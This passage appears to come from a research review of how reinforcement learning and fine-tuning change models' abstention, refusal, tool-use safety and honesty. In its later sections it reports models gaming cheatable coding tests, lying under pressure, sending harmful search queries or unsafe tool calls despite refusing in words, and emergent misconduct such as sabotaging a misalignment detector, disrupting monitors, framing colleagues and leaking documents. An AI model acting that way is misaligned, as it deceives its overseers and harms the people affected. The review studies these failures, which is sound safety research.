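The model trained without unanswerable questions almost never abstained. It was also about 10 points more accurate than the full model, a much larger gap than Shi and colleagues found. Much of that gap comes from solvable questions that the full model declined to answer. When the full model did answer, it was right 71.9% of the time, compared with about 67.8% for the other model.

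The starting model said "I don't know" twice as often to answerable questions as to unanswerable ones, so its abstentions didn't show that it had noticed a problem. After training, it abstained more often on unanswerable questions. The model also had to explain what was missing, and a judge accepted its explanation for 81% of its abstentions on unanswerable questions. This is better evidence than the abstention rate alone that the model had found the gap in the question.

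Neither experiment includes a run trained on code alone. Code training would create a similar incentive, since contest problems have solutions and a reply that no solution exists fails the tests. If the lack of unanswerable problems is the whole cause, code training should reduce abstention too. But the effect might be weaker, because a guessed program almost never passes every test, while a guessed number is sometimes right. When all the attempts in a GRPO group earn zero, they don't train the model away from abstaining. Code training would also not reward the model for putting a number in a box, which is the response the math tests of abstention are designed to catch.

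To separate these explanations, researchers could train four copies of the same starting model for the same number of updates, two on math and two on code, and include unanswerable problems in one run of each pair. For code, these could be problems with contradictory specifications. The difference between the math and code runs without unanswerable problems would be the effect of the domain, and researchers should measure it on factual questions as well as on math and code.

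How often a model abstains also depends on how researchers ask it to. Without further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 71.2% of the SelfAware questions in Liang and colleagues' test. In Shi and colleagues' test, the same model averaged no more than about 20% over three sets that included SelfAware. A difference that large could easily hide a domain effect of a few points, so all four runs would need the same prompt and scoring.

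### AbstentionBench, stage by stage

Kirichenko and colleagues used AbstentionBench to test models from successive training stages of Tülu 3, a series Ai2 trained from Llama 3.1 base models. The figures are average recall.

| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| After SFT | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| After preference tuning | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.66 |

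Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards degrades abstention. But abstention fell by only 2 points in one model size and 1 point in the other, with one model tested per stage, and sampling or training noise could produce differences that small. Average accuracy rose by just a point in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one, so this stage changed little overall. The training also combined math with instruction following, so even a clear fall could not be attributed to math.

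In the smaller model, recall on questions that lack necessary context dropped sharply during SFT, before reinforcement learning began. These questions are the kind closest to Shi and colleagues' rewritten problems. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the SFT data contained too few prompts of this kind. If so, the cause would be the same as in the math runs, although the training method was different.

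The benchmark's best-known result is a much larger fall in recall among reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had a recall of 0.46, compared with 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1-32B had 0.43, compared with 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. Kirichenko and colleagues report the mean of these two gaps, 20 and 28 percentage points, as "24% on average". Recall also fell on math and science questions.

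But both reasoning models learned by SFT on another model's reasoning, so the comparison is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning. As with refusal, imitating long reasoning seems to do far more damage than the reinforcement learning stages that researchers have measured. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had a recall of 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69, although the two are not a matched pair.

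The models often expressed doubts in their reasoning but left them out of their final answers. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same on one math set and got worse on another. The test procedure may partly explain this, because they stopped the reasoning at the limit and inserted the words "Final Answer" before s1.1's reply, which encourages a definite answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, so prompting could restore some of the lost behaviour.

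### Can a full training pipeline reduce hallucination?

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning when it follows SFT on reasoning. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, they measured accuracy on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. All four models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning did better than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone mostly did worse, and one, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Models trained by SFT alone lost between 0.4 and 9.6 percentage points, averaged over the two sets.

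These results don't contradict the hallucination tax, because every question in the two sets has an answer. A model that started guessing instead of abstaining would gain accuracy whenever a guess was right, so it could improve on this measure and still invent answers to unanswerable questions. To detect that, researchers need to count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the training pipeline. For Qwen3-32B, Yao and colleagues compared one model with its reasoning mode switched on and off, which measures the effect of reasoning before an answer, not of training. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 because running V3's base model, from which R1 was trained, was too expensive. The models trained by reinforcement learning alone came from different developers. Yao and colleagues also found that such models often got stuck repeating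 a flawed line of thought or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. Failures like these could explain much of a 30-point drop even if the model's knowledge didn't change.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, 2025) reports the opposite pattern. Hallucination rates rose on three other benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning, and most errors in 200 examined cases came from incorrect reasoning steps. This study and the one with the opposite result could both be right about the models they tested, since they used different benchmarks and neither varied the training stages within one model. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) treats the effect of full training pipelines as unresolved.

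### Repairing models that already reason

Shi and colleagues prevented the loss by changing the data from the start. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse the loss after it had occurred. They first compared reasoning models from six families with instruction-tuned versions. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining relative to answering, even with a prompt warning that information might be missing. They also wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, although they had usually noted the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning.

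Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four reasoning models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, on a mix in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. They compared three rewards. One paid only for the right outcome, whether that was a correct answer or an abstention. Another also charged for length. Their own reward, called SURE, charged for the share of the reasoning that came after the model first noted that something was missing:

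reward = 0.5 + 0.5 · (1 if the outcome is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 · (n − k) / n

n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model first notes the missing information in sentence 10 of 40 but abstains only at the end, it earns 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops and abstains at sentence 10, it earns 1.

All three rewards improved abstention. SURE's average gain was 14.7% according to the abstract and 17.5 points according to the results section. SURE also shortened the reasoning by 44%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points with SURE, 2 with the outcome-only reward and 9 with the length penalty. Because the outcome-only reward also improved abstention, much of the gain probably came from the unanswerable questions in the data, and SURE's main effect was probably to shorten the reasoning.

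With 60% of the questions unanswerable, a model that always abstained would get more reward than one that always answered. Yet the models lost little accuracy and still answered most of the questions they could answer before, so they must have learned to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The test questions came from the same two benchmarks as the training data, so it is not yet known how well the models can do this on unfamiliar kinds of question.

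## What happens to refusal when the training tasks use search and tools?

After reinforcement learning with a search tool, models refuse in writing about as often as before, but they often send harmful queries to the search engine, even in responses that refuse. Access to the tool is part of the problem, since models with no search training also become less safe once they can search. Neither of the two main experiments includes a matched run without search, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from learning to search and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

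### Training a model to search

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained four instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, to answer questions using search. The questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and many require several facts. For example, one asks who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where a certain politician's party operates. To answer, the model searches for the politician, learns that the party is Mexican, and then searches for the election. The models searched either a copy of Wikipedia or Google. Training used PPO and GRPO, with a small KL penalty (β = 0.001) and one seed per configuration.

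The reward depended on the answer and on the format, which required reasoning, then a search, then an answer:

| Final answer | Required format | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 1.0 |
| Correct | No | 0.8 |
| Wrong, but a retrieved passage contains the right one | Yes | 0.3 |
| Wrong, and no retrieved passage contains the right one | Yes | 0.2 |
| Wrong | No | 0.1 |
| None | No | 0 |

A model that already knows the answer gets a reward of 0.8 for answering immediately, 1.0 for searching first, and 0 for simply refusing. None of the training questions is harmful, so the reward doesn't directly penalize refusing harmful requests, but it does make searching first the best policy on every training question.

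The researchers tested safety with harmful one-sentence requests from four public benchmarks, 871 of them in the main evaluation. An AI judge scored three things from 0 to 100, with higher scores being safer: how firmly each response refused, how harmless the whole response was, and how harmless each search query was. A query gets 100 if the search would not turn up help with a harmful activity and 0 if it would. On a sample of 176 queries, the judge was within one point of human raters 90% of the time on the original five-point scale, though the humans gave lower scores on average.

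### Refusing in words and searching anyway

In ordinary use, training barely changed written refusal. The refusal score rose from 91.8 to 92.5 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 96.2 to 97.1 for Llama. When asked how to launder money, the trained Qwen model declined and instead searched for the legal consequences of money laundering.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models under a diagnostic condition that makes them search before they can write a refusal. For the two smaller models, the table shows scores after PPO training with the Wikipedia search, averaged over four versions of the condition. For the two larger models, it shows scores after GRPO training with web search.

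| Model | Refusal, ordinary use | Query safety, ordinary use | Refusal, search first | Query safety, search first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 97.1 | 41.3 | 80.4 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 92.5 | 72.3 | 74.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 94.5 | 22.8 | 77.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 96.0 | 51.0 | 80.8 | 31.5 |

The harmless deflection is typical only of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The 14-billion-parameter model refused just as firmly, but its queries scored 22.8 even without any special condition.

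When they had to search first, the models tended to pass the harmful request to the search engine almost word for word, then search for more specific details. Searching early seems to reduce query safety more than failing to refuse does. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's query safety stayed between 60 and 64 when it had to open with an agreeable phrase but no search. When it had to write a refusal and then search immediately, its refusal score was 92.5, but its query safety was only 46.0.

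Under the most damaging version of the condition, this model's query safety fell from 72.3 to 22.7, a relative drop of 68.6%. Llama's largest drop was 69.6%. Both drops are measured against the same trained model without the condition, although the paper's abstract describes them as relative to the starting models. A different abstract for *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, on the ICML 2026 website, gives the largest drop in query safety as 82.4%.

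As a baseline for measuring the effect of training, the paper's tables include the starting models' query safety under the same condition, which was 36 to 37 for Qwen and 23 to 28 for Llama. Judging by the averages above, PPO training lowered query safety by about 7 points for Qwen and 6 to 11 for Llama. Refusal scores hardly changed, going from 75.3 to 74.9 for Qwen and from 79.2 to 80.4 for Llama. These comparisons are rough because the tables don't show which versions of the condition applied to the starting models. Still, most of the drop in safety under the condition seems to come from searching first, which also makes the starting model less safe.

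Yang and colleagues found larger losses with GRPO than with PPO. They suggest that GRPO more strongly reinforces queries that copy the request, because it gives every token in an attempt the same credit. But their GRPO runs allowed up to four searches per question, while their PPO runs allowed only two, so the algorithm may not be the cause.

### An internal direction and a repair

The researchers also looked for the change inside the models. Like Yong and Bach, they took the difference between average activations in harmful and harmless cases, but they measured activations where the model begins a search query. For Qwen, they compared harmful requests with and without the search-first condition, and for Llama, they compared harmful requests with harmless ones.

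Adding the resulting direction to the starting models' activations raised the number of safe search queries from 78 to 158 out of 267 for Qwen, and from 57 to 132 for Llama. Qwen's direction was nearly at right angles to the one associated with refusal, which fits the finding that a model can refuse and still send a harmful query. After 200 training steps, the models' activations were about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end as the starting models' activations.

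However, it is unclear why adding the direction made queries safer. If it points from harmless to harmful, adding it should have made them less safe. The direction may partly represent the recognition that a request is harmful, like the direction that made Yong and Bach's models refuse more often. The paper may also have reversed a sign.

For the repair, Yang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward during GRPO training:

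reward = task reward − λ · max(0, ĥ · d̂)

Here ĥ is the activation at the start of the query and d̂ is the harmful direction, both scaled to length one, and λ is 16. The training questions were all harmless, but about one query in ten still had a small positive projection onto the harmful direction, averaging about 0.04. The average penalty for these queries was 16 × 0.04 = 0.64, more than half the reward for a correct answer, so even harmless data put strong pressure on the model to change.

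After 200 steps, query safety under the search-first condition was 39.7 for Qwen and 24.8 for Llama, slightly above the starting models' 37.0 and 22.5, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The repair therefore prevents training from lowering query safety, but both models still search unsafely when they search first. Replacing the direction with a random one as a control gave no benefit. However, the random direction never triggered the penalty, so the control didn't test whether an active penalty on some other direction would have worked.

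### Having a search tool or learning to use it?

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two. It tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without search, with search but no further training, and after reinforcement learning to search. The first two columns give the percentage of harmful responses on StrongREJECT and on 919 requests from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB). The third gives accuracy on HotpotQA.

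| Model | StrongREJECT | RRB | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 14.3 | 16.2 | 19.7 |
| Search, no training | 27.3 | 29.1 | 28.1 |
| Search, PPO | 36.3 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| Search, GRPO | 20.0 | 23.0 | 39.7 |

On StrongREJECT, the PPO-trained search agent was 22 points more harmful than the plain model. Access to search added 13 of those points and training added 9. GRPO training made the agent 7.3 points safer than the untrained agent. Both trained agents answered questions about equally well, so learning to search doesn't have to make a model less safe.

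Yang and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Zhan and colleagues list a higher KL coefficient for GRPO (0.05) than for PPO (0.01) because GRPO was less stable. Yang and colleagues used 0.001 for both, so the stronger penalty may explain why Zhan and colleagues' GRPO model stayed safer.

Blocking unsafe queries lowered the PPO model's harmful rate on StrongREJECT from 36.3% to 31.1%, so these queries are only part of the problem. Adding about 12,000 safety prompts to training, with rewards for safe queries and for safe, helpful answers, lowered the rate to 0.2% without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions.

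Other studies confirm that tools affect safety even without further training. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) gave nine models the same web content, either through a tool call or pasted into the prompt as if a tool had returned it. Eight were more harmful after a real call, by 0.05 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, although the smallest of these differences was within the noise. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in refusal appears as soon as a tool is available, before the model is told to use it.

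Neither search experiment included a model trained on the same questions without the search tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) shows that such a control is practical. It compares a vision model trained to crop and zoom into images with one trained without the tool, using the same budget and evaluation. But it measures accuracy and tool use, not safety.

### Other agents trained over many steps

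If acting over several turns were enough to weaken safety, training on computer tasks should weaken it too, but the evidence is mixed. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on demonstrations of ordinary tasks, refusals and safe ways around hazards. They then used GRPO with a reward only for completing ordinary tasks. Task success on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, while the share of attacks avoided on a separate safety test fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. The gain in ability was modest, so longer training might have reduced safety further.

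*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a clearer decline in SEAgent, a computer-use agent trained on tasks it generated. After this training, the agent no longer avoided phishing websites. The paper includes no comparison with self-training on tasks that need no tools.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied a form of preference tuning, direct preference optimization, instead of reinforcement learning. Four models learned first to be safe and then to be helpful in simulated tool tasks, most of them legitimate requests that carry some risk, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived:

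persistence = [Safety(safe, then helpful) − Safety(helpful only)] / [Safety(safe only) − Safety(helpful only)]

The result was 84%. Safety training can therefore survive later training in the same kind of environment. But all four models had scored poorly before Plaut's safety training, even though their developers had already trained them for safety.

### Supervised fine-tuning on agent tasks

The largest reported losses of refusal again come from SFT. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless web or coding tasks. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning.

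| Model | Tasks | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Web | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 | 2.4 → 22.4 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | Web | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 | 5.5 → 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Web | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 | 3.0 → 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Code | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 | 71.8 → 71.8 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | Code | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 | 22.6 → 72.6 |
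| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 | 70.2 → 85.5 |

After fine-tuning, Qwen refused harmful web tasks more often but also completed four times as many. Both numbers could rise because, before fine-tuning, it neither refused nor completed 82.5% of these tasks. Some of the increase in completions may therefore reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness. But Llama's refusals on the web tasks fell sharply, as did all three models' refusals on code tasks.

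The code result for Llama isn't reliable evidence that skill played no part, because the paper reports the fine-tuned model's success on harmless tasks inconsistently. One table shows no change after fine-tuning, but another gives the fine-tuned model's success as 84.3%.

In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on separate sets of about 1,000 tool-use examples, then placed each resulting model in a scenario where it could leak confidential information. The starting model leaked in 4.6% of 1,000 trials. The rate was 15.5% after training on harmless examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.0% after training on examples of the same tasks written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.3% after training on ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset.

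The model that wrote the examples evidently mattered, because the three datasets should have had similar effects if learning to call tools were the whole cause. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, so the effect there could be smaller or absent. Dixit says the experiment can't support claims about reinforcement learning. The experiment also used only one version of the leaking scenario, so the rates might differ with another prompt.

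### Does a refusal in chat carry over to actions?

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, once as ordinary chat and once with tools that could carry them out. A program checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected records. The main measure takes only the requests that a model refused in chat and gives the share that led to an unsafe call when it had tools:

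| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Unsafe call despite refusing in chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 13.2 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 9.8 |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to act on a request it had refused. Command R's low figure is less reassuring because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The prompts used with tools also named the tool to use, so tool access alone doesn't explain the gap between chat and tool use.

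A model can refuse a request in writing and still act on it in the same turn. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a written refusal alongside 33.6% of the calls that seven models made to fetch a web page for a harmful request. Chat-only training to refuse in plain text reduced harmful calls but did not eliminate them in the three cases where the model could still use tools normally.

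### What a three-way run would need to measure

To compare math, code and tool use, researchers would need to take one model that already refuses reliably and train a separate copy on each domain, with matched settings. For tool use, search questions are better than agentic coding environments, where a model may learn to cheat the tests. A fourth run should use the same search questions without the search tool, to isolate the effect of search training. A fifth could give the model several turns with a tool that retrieves nothing, such as a calculator, to test whether acting over several turns is enough to affect refusal.

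Every model should face the same harmful requests with and without tools. Let H(d, t) be the harmful rate after training d, where t is 1 if the test provides tools and 0 if it does not. The part of the search effect that appears only when the model can act is

[H(search, 1) − H(no search, 1)] − [H(search, 0) − H(no search, 0)]

If this is near zero but both brackets are positive, search training has weakened refusal generally. If only the first bracket is positive, a chat test would not detect the weakened refusal.

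Counting harmful calls is not enough either. Nawal and colleagues split the total harm into two parts:

P(harm) = P(call) · P(harm | call) + P(no call) · P(harm | no call)

In tests, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers from memory to most of the others, for a total of 67.2%. A math-trained model could also look safe just because it rarely calls tools.

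For tasks that require action, the test also has to check what happened, such as whether a file was shared or a payment went through, because a model may refuse in words but act anyway, or agree and then fail. Training changes skill as well as willingness, so each harmful task needs a harmless version with the same steps. Researchers could then compare the models on the harmful tasks whose harmless versions every model can complete. They would also need many more tasks than Hahm and colleagues' web test, which appears to have had 63, judging by its percentages. With 63 tasks, the 95% margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 12 points, which is larger than the effect of PPO training on StrongREJECT.

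## Does code training make models dishonest, or does that take tests that can be cheated?

Training on code does not seem to teach models to cheat unless the tests can be cheated. In the best-controlled experiments, cheating became common only when the tests had flaws the model could exploit, and some kinds of deception and sabotage increased too. Lying under pressure fits this pattern less well, because it also increased in two models after ordinary coding tasks. Researchers disagree about how far the effects of cheating spread. Some have found models that sabotage safety research, while others have found almost no misconduct beyond the cheating.

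### Why cheating can look like an effect of code

In math training, the model usually can't see the answer key. In a coding environment, it can often run commands and edit files on the machine that runs the tests, so it has more ways to earn a reward without doing the task. *Avalon-M1* reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during one training run. Several public coding environments had exposed the correct solution or details of the hidden tests. In early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), models found and copied such solutions, so the developers removed the leftover solutions and protected the test files.

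A comparison between a math-trained model and a code-trained one may therefore measure how easily each could cheat. If D is the rate of some dishonest behaviour, two effects need separating:

effect of coding = D(secure tests) − D(starting model)

effect of cheatable tests = D(cheatable tests) − D(secure tests)

Ideally, both coding runs would use the same tasks, so that only the tests differ.

Tests can be more or less secure, and a stronger model may be able to cheat tests that a weaker one can't. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had AI models try to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. On 22.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a fix that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%.

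But a model doesn't necessarily learn to exploit every gap in its tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short problems with two sets of tests, the original ones (about three per problem) and a stricter set of about 105 generated tests per problem. Both versions used the same five seeds and no KL penalty. The original tests regularly rewarded wrong programs, but the share of such rewards did not grow over 400 updates. On new problems, the model trained with the stricter tests was only 0.2 points better. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and the model already made the same mistakes before this training. Zhang did not test the models' honesty, but the result suggests treating accidental gaps in tests separately from deliberate cheating, at least in small models.

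### Ordinary coding tasks compared with cheatable ones

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) make the most direct comparison in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution of five written rules, including being honest and never gaming an evaluation. The training used synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning scored by an AI judge. Two of the resulting models are relevant here. The constitution for the assigned-rules model states that the rules apply simply because it assigns them, while the constitution for the value-grounded model derives the other rules from loyalty to America.

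Each model then received 50 updates of either ordinary or cheatable coding training. The ordinary training used bug-fixing tasks from a collection called SWE-smith, and the scoring program restored the test files before grading so that editing them would not help. The cheatable training used a mix of programming tasks whose checks the model could exploit.

The researchers measured cheating with ImpossibleBench, which changes the tests of existing programming problems so that the tests contradict the task. No correct solution can pass, and the prompt tells the model to stop and report faulty tests, so any pass counts as cheating. They measured lying with MASK, the honesty test described earlier. The table gives percentages.

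| Measure | Model | Before | After ordinary coding | After cheatable coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on Impossible-LiveCodeBench | Assigned rules | 0.5 | 0.5 | 52 |
| Cheating on Impossible-LiveCodeBench | Value-grounded | below 6.4 | 6.4 | 13 |
| Lying on MASK | Assigned rules | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.4 |
| Lying on MASK | Value-grounded | 18.2 | 22.7 | 20.0 |

Impossible-LiveCodeBench has 204 usable tasks, so 0.5% is one task and 6.4% is 13 tasks. On Impossible-SWEbench, which uses faults in real repositories, ordinary coding training lowered both models' cheating below its starting rate. Cheating therefore depended mainly on whether the training rewarded it, although the difference is much clearer for the assigned-rules model. Training on the cheatable tasks also raised the released gpt-oss-20b's cheating on Impossible-LiveCodeBench from 3% to 38%, but Khursheed and colleagues did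 not give that model the ordinary coding training.

By contrast, ordinary coding training raised the rate of lying by about 5.5 points, averaged over the two models, and cheatable tests added less than one point more. The cheatable tests appeared to make the assigned-rules model lie more and the value-grounded model lie less, which looks like variation between runs. If the 5.5-point rise is real, it doesn't require cheatable tests.

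Khursheed and colleagues have no matching run on math, so reinforcement learning in general, rather than code specifically, may have made the models lie more. Or further training may have weakened the honesty rule. The models' trained preference for American companies did weaken after ordinary coding, and also after a separate run on harmless chat. But before the coding stage, the models already lied about as often as the released gpt-oss-20b, so losing the rule would not fully explain why they then lied more.

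Ordinary coding training had mixed effects on other behaviour. School of Reward Hacks is a set of 1,073 mostly non-coding requests that state a flawed scoring rule, such as grading a thank-you note by how many grateful phrases it contains. The assigned-rules model exploited these rules 23% of the time before ordinary coding training and 30% after it. In simulated office scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak documents, the models took harmful actions in 7.0% and 3.0% of cases after ordinary coding training, no more than before it. Training on tests that could be cheated raised that rate slightly. At most 0.5% of answers to unrelated questions were openly malicious after any kind of training.

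### Can chat or constitution training offset the cheating?

Khursheed and colleagues also added questions about the constitution to the cheatable coding tasks. Each update included 125 of these questions, which made up about a quarter of the text the model generated, and the AI judge scored the answers. As a control, other runs added the same number of ordinary chat requests instead. The coding tasks stayed the same, so the comparison separates the effect of what the questions taught from the effect of more training.

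The models trained with constitution questions cheated on ImpossibleBench at least as much as those trained with chat. On School of Reward Hacks, they exploited the scoring rule less often, 26% and 24% of the time, compared with 37% for both models trained with chat. Some of the constitution questions were about not gaming a metric, but all the questions were single-turn conversations. The models applied what they learned to other single-turn requests, but not to programming with tools.

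### How good is the control?

The two kinds of coding training differ in their tasks as well as their tests. SWE-smith consists of bug fixes, while the cheatable mix also includes competition problems, synthetic programming tasks and rewrites of parts of software libraries. Each model also had only one ordinary run. Khursheed and colleagues planned three cheatable runs per model but discarded one of the assigned-rules runs because its reasoning was missing on most turns.

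The ordinary tasks weren't completely cheat-proof either. Rajan examined 873 SWE-smith attempts in which an AI agent passed the tests with a fix that differed from the reference fix, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of these fixes to be wrong. Some of the wrong fixes were tailored to the particular case that the test checked. Restoring the test files protects against a model editing them, but not against fixes like these. The ordinary run may therefore have rewarded a little cheating, which would make the two kinds of training look more alike than they are.

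OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a cleaner comparison, in which two copies of a model from the o3-mini family trained on the same programming tasks with different graders. By the end of training, the copy with a weak grader that missed changes to the tests tried to cheat about 80% of the time, while the copy with a strict grader almost never tried.

Outside programming, the researchers tested whether the models would confidently answer questions that required tools they did not have, and whether they would remove safety checks to make a system more efficient. Both behaviours became more common during training with the weak grader and less common with the strict one. So the same coding tasks made this model more honest about its tools when the tests were good and less honest when they were poor. However, the cheating model did not invent more facts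 about events after its training data ended, and neither model gave any malicious answers on the main misalignment test.

This result doesn't contradict the rise in lying on MASK, because the tests measure different things. A weak grader rewards claiming that a program works when it doesn't, which is similar to claiming to have used a missing tool. MASK measures lying under pressure, which neither kind of coding training directly rewards.

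Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated this kind of comparison with more runs in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, using a prompt that described ways to cheat. They also made a version of the environment without the exploitable flaws, and ran each condition five times. Misalignment rose around the time a model began to cheat, and runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. Training in the patched environment also gave lower misalignment scores. However, the patched version is a fair control only if honest solutions could still earn a reward there, because a model would hardly change if every attempt failed.

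### How far does the effect spread?

The strongest evidence for broad effects comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that other misconduct appeared when the model learned to cheat. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on the study's own code, it deliberately wrote a poor tool for detecting its own misalignment. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this kind of spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct.

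After safety training on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Khursheed and colleagues found something similar with constitution questions. More varied safety training did work. Making the environments impossible to cheat also helped, but removing examples of cheating from the training data did not. When cheating failed about half the time, the effect on the model's wider behavior was roughly half as large.

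The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). It trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models on programming contest problems with three exploitable flaws. The models learned about the flaws either from hints in the prompt or from training on about 70,000 synthetic documents before reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses. The rows for prompt hints show three of the four runs that the paper lists as the most misaligned with hints, while the rows for documents include every run that learned to cheat.

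| Model | Source of knowledge | Average of six tests | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt hints | 4.0 | 1 | 18 |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt hints | 6.4 | 7 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt hints | 4.1 | 18 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, first seed | Documents | 12.8 | 4 | 65 |
| Olmo 7B, second seed | Documents | 10.0 | 10 | 39 |
| Olmo 32B, first seed | Documents | 6.3 | 9 | 25 |
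| Olmo 32B, second seed | Documents | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

In the framing test, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its role by falsely accusing a human colleague of breaking the rules. This test dominates the averages. It accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points in the first Olmo 7B run, so that model's misalignment was mostly confined to this test. Two seeds also gave different results, 65% and 39%, so a single run can establish little.

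Golechha and colleagues trained control models in the same environments with the flaws disabled. After learning to cheat, Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its control. The evidence is weaker for Olmo 7B, because its control also became slightly more misaligned. That small change can't have come from cheating, so the coding tasks or reinforcement learning itself may have caused it.

The least evidence that cheating spreads to other misconduct comes from models trained without being given any information about cheats. The researchers who built the cheatable environments used in Khursheed and colleagues' study had earlier trained two larger models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, by reinforcement learning alone. Both learned to cheat, including on some unfamiliar tasks, and became more willing to seek reward when it was obvious how to get it. But they showed almost no new misconduct on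 the kinds of test MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. This was still true when a prompt called cheating harmful and unacceptable and the models cheated anyway.

### Prior knowledge, the model or the tests?

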